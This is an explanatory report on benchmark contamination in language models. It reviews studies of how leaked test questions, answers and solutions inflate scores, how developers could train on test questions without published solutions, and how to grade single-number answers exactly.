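
These results don't show how much a solution adds to the effect of a leak, because the researchers had no control over what the models had seen. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled this by pre-training models from scratch on educational web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH's test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. Models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text, so the copies replaced web pages.

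Up to about 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of an uncontaminated model. At around 100 copies, it jumped almost to its maximum.

The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (words and word fragments), so 100 copies made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens the largest model trained on, and about 20% of the smallest model's training text. A benchmark would be a far smaller share of a leading model's data. But larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 doesn't apply to leading models.

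The models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. The researchers reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change lowered accuracy to that of an uncontaminated model, at most 0.04%. In the ferry problem, for example, a model could answer the original correctly but fail if the 48 passengers became 80.

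Even a single copy made the models better at predicting the published solutions, although it didn't help them get answers right. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the solutions, token by token, and fitted a curve to estimate how well an uncontaminated model could ever do with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had seen one copy already did better than that estimate. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five sizes of model, but the result suggests that a leak can be measurable long before it affects the score.

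#### Long solutions are harder to recite

The researchers also found that accuracy fell as the published solution got longer. A contaminated model gets the answer by reciting the solution, and each extra token is another chance to go wrong. They describe the process with a formula. Suppose that the model's average surprise at the correct token in position t is

Lₜ = E + A × t^(−α)

Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. E is a floor that the surprise never goes below, A sets how much surprise there is above the floor at the start, and α sets how quickly that extra surprise shrinks as the model gets further into the text. Adding up the surprise over a solution of T tokens gives the approximate probability that the model recites all of it:

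P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

There are three cases:

- **E is above zero.** The probability falls exponentially with length. For example, with E = 0.01 and A = 0, the model has a 37% chance of reciting 100 tokens but only a 2% chance of reciting 400.
- **E is close to zero and α is at most 1.** The probability falls more slowly, but it still approaches zero for very long solutions.
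- **E is close to zero and α is above 1.** The model becomes surer so quickly that the probability levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)). It can then recite solutions of any length with a fixed chance of success.

Scores also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. Scores stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, models trained on few copies lost about half their accuracy, while the accuracy of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of around 400.

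This makes temperature a possible test for contamination. A model that is reciting a solution may be unable to continue after phrasing a step differently, while one that understands the problem can carry on. The test would need checking on larger models, though, because a capable model that has seen the solution might fail to recite it and still solve the problem.

#### What this implies for bare answers

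The researchers put the full solution after the problem in every copy, so their experiment shows what happens when questions and solutions leak together, but not what happens when only the questions leak.

The effect of length casts some doubt on the idea that a worked solution always gives away more than a bare answer. The ferry solution is about 60 tokens long, and "3/8" is about three. With E = 0.01 and A = 0, a model would recite the solution correctly 55% of the time and the bare answer 98% of the time. So a model that had seen only the question and the answer might recall the answer more reliably than one that had to recite the solution first.

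That calculation assumes that the model assigns each token the same probability in both cases, which is probably wrong. After "18/48 =", the next few tokens are easy to predict, while "3/8" straight after the question is harder to predict because no working comes before it. A model can also depart from the published wording and still get the right answer. So the solution might help or hinder recall, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

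A solution could also teach the model a method, which a bare answer can't do directly. The MATH experiment showed no sign of this, but its models could solve almost no problems without a leak. Larger models can probably learn more from worked solutions, since the Olmo 3 models that Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on items with reasoning also improved on items they hadn't seen.

#### Later training can wear a leak away

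Schaeffer and colleagues also kept training their models on new web text. This improved the uncontaminated models' predictions of the MATH solutions but worsened those of the contaminated models, because the copies now made up a smaller share of their training data.

Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set also had a mixed effect, helping models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and hurting those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models apparently learned some general skill from the training set, but not enough to make up for the memorised solutions they forgot. A drop in test scores after legitimate training could therefore mean that a model has forgotten solutions it memorised from the test set.

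### Leaking one part at a time

To find out which part of a test item inflates scores when it leaks into training data, researchers have to leak the parts separately. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, did this for machine translation, where each item has a source sentence and a reference translation. They first removed test sentences that were already in their training data, then trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. From points partway through that training, they continued with versions of the data that included only the test's source sentences, only its translations, or both together in the test's format.

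Leaking both sides of the translation pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the reference translation. The smaller model gained at most about 9 points. Leaking only one side had smaller effects that varied from language to language.

Leaked pairs are also good training material, so the researchers checked whether the models had simply become better translators by testing them on sentences from the following year, which had not leaked. Compared with the clean model, the models that had seen only one side of the pairs did about equally well on both years. Those that had seen complete pairs improved by up to 26 points more on the leaked year than on the following year, so most of their gain on the leaked year did not reflect better translation.

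The researchers leaked each item 1, 10 or 100 times. More copies of the complete pairs generally meant a larger gain, but more copies of only one side of each pair made little difference.

In one experiment, leaking a test's source sentences and translations as separate pieces of text raised scores more than leaking the translations alone. Scores rose further when the model read both pieces in the same training step, and complete pairs in the test's format had the largest effect. Keeping a benchmark's answer key in a separate file might therefore help a little, but a model can still connect the questions to their answers.

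These results count against publishing a benchmark's answer key. The source sentence corresponds to the question and the translation to the answer, and the damage comes from leaking the two together. A benchmark that leaves out worked solutions but publishes its answers still exposes both. The comparison isn't exact, because a translation is much longer than a number. A translation also has no separate reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much worse a leak would be with solutions added.

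The timing of the leak also mattered. Early leaks raised scores sharply, but the gains then faded. In one case, a gain of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more training steps. The largest lasting gain came from spreading test items evenly through training, which is probably closer to what happens when copies of a benchmark are scattered across the web. The models also gained almost nothing from leaks in three languages otherwise missing from their training data, so they seem to need some basic ability before they can use a leaked answer.

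#### Earlier experiments

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had tried something similar in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, using GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. They pre-trained one version with no deliberate leak, one with the text of the test items, and one with that text plus the test's instructions and the correct answers.

| Test | No leak | Text only | Text, instructions and answers |
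|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 16.44 | 17.91 | 19.49 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentences) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |

The scores for SQuAD and the news summaries measure overlap with the correct text, and the other two are percentages of correct answers. On SQuAD and the summaries, adding the answers raised scores more than adding the text alone. SST-2 seems not to follow this pattern, but all three models scored below the roughly 56% that a program would get by always answering "positive". On MMLU, all three scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Only the first two rows are useful evidence about leaks, and they agree with the translation results.

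Jiang and colleagues also found that more copies didn't always raise scores. On several tests, scores rose at first but started to fall at about 10 copies, and at 20 they were sometimes lower than with no leak. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no fall in accuracy on MATH, and the translation models mostly kept gaining up to 100 copies. The effect of repetition evidently depends on the model and the task, so nobody can say in general how many copies of a benchmark are dangerous.

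Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of leaking answers without their questions. They continued pre-training a larger GPT-2 model on altered test sets, then fine-tuned it on legitimate training data. When they leaked only the summaries from three summarisation tests, the model did worse than one with no leak. They don't count leaked questions without answers as contamination, because such text gives no direct signal of the right answer.

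They also found that training on the test set often helped no more than training on the same amount of similar material, which suggests the models gained from practice rather than recall. But the fine-tuning may have hidden some of the recall, as it did in the MATH experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar result in research on code, where leaked pairs had a large effect on language models tested straight after pre-training but little effect on those fine-tuned before testing.

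### Questions with and without solutions online

Another approach is to compare existing questions whose solutions are online with those whose solutions aren't. This is closer to the choice benchmark authors face, and it uses much stronger models.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) tests university-level mathematical proofs. It used an AI research tool to search the web for solutions to its 272 problems. The search gave reliable results for 214 problems, of which 88 had solutions online and 126 did not. Human graders had marked proofs by five leading models, and none did significantly better on the problems with solutions online.

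*AICrypto* (2025) makes a similar comparison for cryptography challenges, in which a model must break a flawed security system. Official solutions were online for 85 challenges but not for the other 65. Models tended to do worse on those with online solutions.

These results suggest that having solutions online doesn't give models a large advantage, but the comparisons could easily miss a moderate one. If a model solves about half the problems, comparing 88 problems with 126 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly 20 percentage points. For the cryptography challenges, the difference would have to be about 23 points to have the same chance of being detected.

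The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. Organisers may be more likely to write up the hardest challenges, for example, which would explain why models did worse on them. A solution on the web also may not enter a model's training data. *QEDBENCH* argues that its problems resist memorisation because they require long, rigorous arguments. That's plausible for proofs, but it wouldn't apply to a test that accepts a single number, because a model would need to remember only the final answer.

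### The missing comparison

These studies support the claim that some models learn published solutions, but they don't show how much the solutions add once the answer key is public, because none of them compares a model trained on questions with bare answers to one trained on the same questions with full solutions. The translation results suggest that questions paired with answers can do a great deal of harm even without solutions. The best remaining reason to leave out solutions is that a model might learn a method from them as well as an answer.

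An experiment could measure this fairly directly. Researchers would write new numeric problems and train otherwise identical models on the questions alone, the questions with final answers, or the questions with worked solutions. Because the solutions add length, the researchers should compare the models twice, once with the same number of copies of each problem and once with the same total length of training text. They would also need a model that can solve some of the problems without a leak, unlike the small models in the MATH experiment.

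Each model would then take the original test, a version with different numbers, and a set of unfamiliar problems on the same topics. If solutions mainly help models recall answers, any advantage over answers alone should disappear when the numbers change. If the advantage survives the new numbers but not the unfamiliar problems, the models have learned how to solve those particular items and little else. That would be the strongest case for leaving the solutions out, because changing the numbers would no longer reveal the leak. If the advantage extends to the unfamiliar problems, the models have learned some mathematics from the solutions.

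## How models can be trained on a question without its worked solution

Leaving out a worked solution protects a test only if developers can't easily replace it, which was the last of the four premises behind the practice. Even when no solution is online, a developer who has the question and the final answer can train on them. The developer can train the model to memorise the answer, have a model write solutions until some reach the answer, or use reinforcement learning, which needs no written solution.

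### Memorising the answer alone

A model could memorize "3/8" as the answer to the ferry question, much as a person memorizes someone's phone number. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much such memorization can raise a score, using tasks that a model cannot solve any other way.

One task asks for a Python program that keeps the records whose value reaches some threshold. The model chooses the threshold from 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each task carries an arbitrary code, and an invented registry assigns one of the four thresholds to that code. A separate program inserts the model's choice into the Python script and runs it on hidden data, where only the registered threshold passes every check. A model can't infer this threshold from the task, so an untrained model is right about 25% of the time.

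Singh built 2,048 of these task families, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Each adapter was trained on the registered values for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so the gains can't come from one half being easier.

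| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four gains are statistically clear. In the earlier formula, with s at about 0.25 and every answer exposed, they correspond to recall rates r of 4% to 14%. These rates are low given that each association appeared 64 times in training (32 copies in each of two formats). The settings may partly explain this. Singh appears to have run the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full strength, and tested Gemma on SQL at a temperature of 1.8, which makes its choices much more random. The gains are therefore a poor guide to how large an effect a real leak would have.

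The gains also survived rewording. They were 3.21 to 10.31 points on paraphrased tasks, and 2.80 to 5.60 points when Singh renamed the tables or data fields. Singh kept each task's code the same in every version, so a model could ignore the wording and go by the code, a label that a reworded ferry puzzle doesn't have. This could explain why the gains survived here, while rewording the problems eliminated the gain in the MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues.

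*LeakScale* contains no mathematics, and picking one of four invented values is easier than producing a number without options to choose from. Singh also trained only one adapter for each combination of model, language and half, so a second training run could give somewhat different figures. The experiment still shows that a model can gain from an answer without reasoning, because the values were invented and there was no reasoning to learn.

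### Writing the solution again

A developer who wants worked solutions can have a model attempt each question many times and keep the attempts that end in the right answer. Researchers call this rejection sampling. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is still 47%. The 5% model would produce about three correct attempts out of 64, and without the answer key the developer would have to work out which ones they were.

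*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) used this method on GSM8K's official training questions, which anyone may train on. Mistral-7B wrote 64 solutions to each of 6,961 questions, about 445,000 in total. The researchers removed duplicates and solutions with the wrong final answer, which left about 175,000, an average of 25 per question. They didn't check the reasoning, because doing so by hand would have taken too much work.

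They then fine-tuned five small models on either GSM8K's published solutions or the rebuilt ones. Models trained on the rebuilt solutions scored 9 to 14 points higher on the GSM8K test. GPT2-Medium scored 7.9% with the published solutions and 21.4% with the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt set had 25 times as many examples, and models trained on it saw about five times as many in total, counting repeats, so the higher scores don't show that Mistral-7B's solutions are better than the published ones. But a developer with an answer key can always make more solutions, so the lack of published ones need not be much of a handicap.

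In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same technique to test questions. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ordinary reasoning examples. They fine-tuned another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six whole benchmarks with solutions, each repeated three times. The contaminated model averaged 53.27% on the six benchmarks, 10.80 points higher than the clean model's 42.47%.

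The benchmarks' authors wrote none of those solutions. QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, made up to 64 attempts at each question. The study's researchers kept an attempt that matched the answer key, or a random wrong one if none matched. QwQ-32B solved an average of 86% of the questions across the benchmarks, ranging from 57% on Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, to 100% on AMC 2023, a school competition.

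On Minerva Math, the contaminated model gained about 10 points, even though QwQ-32B had failed on more than two fifths of the questions. The contaminated model scored 44.49%, compared with 37.50% for a clean model trained on 1.2 million examples, nearly 90 times as many. On AMC 2023, the contaminated model gained nothing, even though every solution reached the right answer. The gain therefore depended on more than the quality of the rebuilt solutions.

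In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took three models that had already learned to reason at length and trained them on half of each benchmark, again with written reasoning. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. Two of the models also became more confident on the half they hadn't seen, by a similar margin. The researchers suggest that the models learned a way of reasoning that carried over to similar questions. This is only a hint that rebuilt solutions teach a method, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

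The study didn't include a model trained on the same questions with only the final answers, so it can't show how much of the 10.80-point gain came from the worked solutions. It does show that a model can gain a lot even if the benchmark's authors don't publish their own solutions.

### One update of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a developer train a model without collecting worked solutions. The reward is usually 1 if the model's final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question.

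Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at the ferry question and two of them end in 3/8. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A limit called clipping discourages large changes to any token's probability in a single update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

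The advantage applies to every token in the attempt. If a correct attempt contains "24 − 6 = 18", those tokens get the same 1.73 as the "3/8" at the end. So the model trains on intermediate steps it wrote itself, and the only outside information is the final answer.

More generally, if a share p of the attempts is correct, a correct attempt gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight gets 2.65, so rare successes have a bigger influence. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method therefore works only on questions the model can sometimes solve. For a very hard question, a developer might need many more attempts or a better model to start from.

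A test-only benchmark with numeric answers suits this training well. The algorithm needs questions with short answers that a program can check, and it doesn't use worked solutions. With proofs or essays, a person or another model would have to judge each attempt. Asking for single numbers to make marking easy also makes the benchmark easy to train on, even if its authors left out the solutions to discourage training.

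Some evidence suggests that training on leaked questions without their solutions matters less than it might. Wang and colleagues gave a short run of reinforcement learning to their cleanly fine-tuned model, which had scored 38.41% on average. It reached 40.53% when it trained only on unrelated questions and 39.72% when the training also included half of the benchmark questions, so the leaked questions evidently didn't help. But even clean training barely helped. The researchers say that they kept the run short to save money and that large improvements usually take thousands of steps, so the result doesn't show that a long run on leaked questions would be harmless.

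### Training without an answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models without even the answer key. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each test question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of those attempts, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label. If 30 of the 64 attempts at the ferry question give 3/8 and 20 give 1/4, the training rewards 3/8.

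They trained each model on the questions of one benchmark and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows scores before and after this training, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

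The trained models could do better than the original model's majority vote. New majority votes are taken from the model's answers during training, so the labels improve as the model does. Scores also came close to those from training on the test questions with the true answers.

Zuo and colleagues present this as a way for models to adapt to new problems, not as a way to cheat. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks other than the one it trained on, which suggests that it did more than settle on a list of answers. But the score of a model trained on the test questions for many rounds isn't comparable with that of a model given them for the first time. Leaderboard readers couldn't tell the two apart unless the developer disclosed the training.

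Voting works badly when the model is usually wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.1% on GPQA Diamond before training, where guessing gets 25%, and slightly lower afterward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and then gains votes from round to round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority.

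According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vote can go wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a small sample happens to favour a different one. Taking more samples fixes only the second problem. If a model usually takes a quarter of the original 48 passengers, 1/4 will win the vote however many samples are taken, and training will make the mistake more common. With an answer key, the developer could reward the correct answer, 3/8, even if only one attempt in 64 reached it. The key is therefore especially useful for training on benchmark questions that the model finds hard.

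### Old leaks in Qwen2.5

The largest gains in the table are for a Qwen2.5 model on well-known mathematics benchmarks. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on such benchmarks even with random rewards, while Llama models gained little or nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether Qwen2.5 had already seen the questions.

They gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word.

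| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only this part of the question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, which explains the zeros. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the test and also found strong signs of leakage on older mathematics sets and none on the newest.

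This is good evidence of a leak, because mathematical ability doesn't help a model guess the exact wording of a question. But the model's responses included coherent reasoning and Python code, and Wu and colleagues think its training data probably contained worked solutions too, so this isn't evidence about leaks of bare answers alone.

#### Why random rewards can work

Wu and colleagues then trained the models with deliberately bad rewards and tested them on MATH-500. One version gave each attempt a reward of 1 with 50% probability, whatever its answer, and another rewarded a common wrong answer. Both noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

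Much of the improvement came from overcoming a formatting problem, not from better mathematics. The Qwen base model scores far lower when the question comes in the official chat format, which wasn't in its pre-training data. The training mostly brought it back to the score it could already reach without the format. The same problem may have lowered some of the starting scores in the TTRL experiments, which would make the gains look bigger than they were.

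Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to memory and trace it to the clipping step. Suppose clipping starts when a token's probability changes by 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Between the limits, random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often. Below the lower limit, clipping cancels the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones. The probability can never pass the upper limit, where clipping would cancel the upward pushes, so on average the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and has no such drift.

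Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly favours. If the model has memorised the solution to a MATH-500 problem, the answer it favours will often be the right one. So reinforcement learning can bring out solutions that leaked into earlier training data, even when the rewards carry no information about the answers.

#### Fresh problems

To see what happens without a leak, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems at random. A typical answer is 8586.00036544592. A reward that required an exact match would almost always be 0, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward was

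r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + 0.000001), 1)

An answer of 8586 to this problem scores 0.9998, and an answer of 8500 scores 0.495. A numeric answer key is convenient for training only if the model gets the exact number reasonably often, or if the developer gives partial credit for close answers.

The researchers trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains at most. When they reversed the correct rewards, performance collapsed.

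The researchers conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because of Qwen2.5's memory, not its mathematical strength. They are probably right about its memory, given how many questions it could complete. But the new problems are also pure arithmetic with long decimal answers, and their reward is graded. Some of the contrast with MATH-500 could come from these differences. The result for correct rewards is more straightforward. It shows that a model can learn to solve new problems of the same kind from questions and numeric answers alone.

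### Accidental exposure

One reply is that someone has to decide to train a model in these ways. A web crawler that collects the ferry question with "3/8" beneath it collects no reasoning and doesn't generate 64 attempts at the problem. If most leaks happen by accident in pre-training, leaving out the solutions could still reduce what models learn from those leaks.

The cost of rebuilding solutions is a weaker obstacle. Making 64 attempts at each question in a 500-question benchmark takes 32,000 attempts, a small fraction of what Gangwar and colleagues generated for GSM8K. Zuo and colleagues ran each of their experiments on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which any serious developer can afford.

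Accidental leaks are worth preventing even when their effect seems to fade, because post-training can bring it back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers took models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters and put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items near the start of an extra 25 billion tokens of pre-training. By the end of those tokens, the effect on scores could be close to zero. When the researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, the advantage over uncontaminated models returned. It appeared only on the leaked benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, but also on related tests that hadn't leaked after GRPO. A developer who checked scores only before post-training could therefore miss the leak.

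The argument from intent is also weaker in post-training than in pre-training. Developers routinely collect questions with checkable answers, have models write solutions to them, and use them for reinforcement learning. They intend to train on the collection, but they may not know that it contains a test. The German consortium behind Soofi S made this kind of mistake when its software treated GPQA's questions as training data. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that research on detecting leaks has largely overlooked the reinforcement learning stage. If a question and its numeric answer are in such a collection, the developer's ordinary software can produce the missing reasoning without anyone intending it.

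## Answers that are a single number and how they are graded

Short numeric answers make a benchmark convenient for reinforcement learning, but authors mostly choose them because they are easy to grade.

### What counts as a single number

A standalone numeral is a final answer that is a single number written as an integer, decimal, fraction or percentage, with no words, units or variables. Examples are −7, 0.375, 3/8 and 37.5%. These numbers are all rational, meaning they can be written as one integer divided by another. A benchmark that accepts only standalone numerals therefore can't use irrational numbers such as π/4 and √2 as exact answers.

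Other benchmarks define single-number answers differently. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the answers to 5,062 undergraduate problems into ten types and gives π/4 as its example of a "numerical value". Some of the examples below also come from that paper.

| Answer type | Example | How it differs from a standalone numeral |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | B | A program can grade it, but the options help the model |
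| Expression with variables | x² + 1 | 1 + x² is also correct, and so is (x + 1)² − 2x |
| Interval | (−∞, −1] | x ≤ −1 means the same thing |
| Set or list | {2, 5} | The order may or may not matter, and a response can be half right |
| Quantity with a unit | 3 hours | 180 minutes is also correct |
| Proof | A written argument | A person, a model or a proof checker has to go through every step |

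Multiple choice is the closest alternative to single-number answers, and it is even simpler to grade because the grader only has to match a letter. But a model can guess, or try each option instead of working out the answer. In *FERMAT*, a test of arithmetic, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2023) object that the options turn a calculation into a classification task.

If the answer is a standalone numeral, a short program can grade it without a human or model judge. Two fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when a × d = b × c, so the program can always tell whether a response matches the key. But mathematicians have proved that no program can decide equality for every pair of expressions involving functions such as sine and absolute value. Graders for such answers rely on simplification rules, which sometimes fail. A numeric grader also takes very little compute, and anyone with the saved responses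 can reproduce the score.

Asking for single-number answers does not prevent contamination. A model that has memorised "3/8" gets the same mark as one that worked it out. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce most of GSM8K's test questions, even though their answers are all integers.

### A grader in six steps

Suppose that a model's response to the ferry question ends with the line "Answer: 37.5%." A program could grade it like this:

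1. Find the final answer. The question told the model to finish with "Answer:" and a number, so the program takes whatever follows the last "Answer:" in the response.
2. Strip the permitted symbols. These are spaces at either end, a closing full stop, commas between groups of three digits, and the dollar signs that LaTeX, a typesetting language, puts around mathematics. This leaves "37.5%".
3. Recognise the form. The program compares the text with patterns for an integer, a decimal, a fraction and a percentage. If none of them fits, it records the response as unreadable.
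4. Convert the number to an exact fraction. Here 37.5% becomes 375/1000, which is 3/8.
5. Compare the fraction with the answer key. The key also has 3/8, so the response is correct.
6. If the two differ, check whether the item allows a tolerance, and accept the response if it is close enough.

A response that the grading program can't read scores zero, just like a wrong one. But if the program counts these responses separately, evaluators can see when a low score comes from formatting.

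Step 4 uses exact fractions because computers normally store decimals in binary, which can only approximate most of them. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3. Most benchmark code is written in Python, which has exact fractions built in.

Without a tolerance, the program gives these results for the ferry question:

| Response | Exact value | Mark | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
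| 3/8 | 3/8 | Correct | Identical to the key |
| 6/8 | 3/8 | Correct | A question that insists on lowest terms needs an extra check |
| 0.375 | 3/8 | Correct | The decimal ends, so it is exact |
| .375 | 3/8 | Correct | The decimal pattern has to allow for the missing zero |
| 37.5% | 3/8 | Correct | The % sign divides by 100 |
| 37.5 | 75/2 | Wrong | A hundred times too large |
| 0.38 | 19/50 | Wrong | Too large by 0.005, so a tolerance could let it through |
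| three eighths | None | Unreadable | Right, but in words |

Marking "three eighths" wrong is harsh, since the model solved the problem. The author could permit words, but the program would then have to recognise "three-eighths", "3 eighths" and the same phrase in other languages. Numbers in digits can also be written in several ways. Sivakumar and Moosavi tested how well models handled arithmetic questions with the numbers rewritten in many forms, such as 5.0, 5.00 and "five" for 5, or 323,640 and 323 640 for 323640. A model can use any of these forms in an answer too. Listing the permitted forms in the question is simpler and fairer.

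### How close is close enough

Some questions have no convenient exact answer. If a circular harbour has a radius of 2 km, the distance around it is 4π km, and the author might accept 12.57. Let x be the model's answer and a the answer in the key. A common rule accepts x if

|x − a| ≤ max(absolute tolerance, relative tolerance × |a|)

The absolute tolerance is a fixed distance from the correct answer, and the relative tolerance is a share of the correct answer. The correct answer to the ferry question is 0.375, so an answer of 0.38 is off by 0.005. It is marked wrong under a relative tolerance of 1%, which allows an error of 0.00375, but right under 2%, which allows 0.0075.

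The rule needs both a relative and an absolute tolerance because each fails in some cases. A relative tolerance allows no error when the correct answer is 0, since any percentage of 0 is 0. An absolute tolerance suits only answers of a similar size. An error of 0.01 is trivial in a population of five million, but if the correct answer is 0.004, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts 0 and even −0.005.

Exact fractions also matter when checking a tolerance. If the correct answer is 0.375 and the absolute tolerance is 0.005, the response 0.38 is on the limit and should pass. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.38 − 0.375 comes out slightly above 0.005, so the program rejects it.

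The author should set a tolerance for each item and leave it at zero for anything that involves counting. If the answer is 1,250 passengers, a tolerance of 1% accepts everything from 1,238 to 1,262, including the off-by-one errors that counting problems are often designed to catch. Some published graders apply a small relative tolerance to every number by default. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 makes no practical difference when the answer is 3/8, but it accepts 20,001 when the answer is 20,000.

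### What the question has to specify

A program can't work out what an ambiguous number was supposed to mean, so the author has to remove the ambiguity in the question.

No finite decimal equals 1/3, so a strict comparison rejects 0.333333 as well as 0.33, which is 1% too small. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose grader rejected 0.333333 for this reason. Its replacement, a program called Math-Verify, allows for rounding and accepts 0.333333. A question writer who wants the exact value should write "Give your answer as a fraction." If a decimal is acceptable, the question should say "Round to three decimal places" and the grader should use an absolute tolerance of 0.0005, which accepts 0.333 and 1/3 but rejects 0.33.

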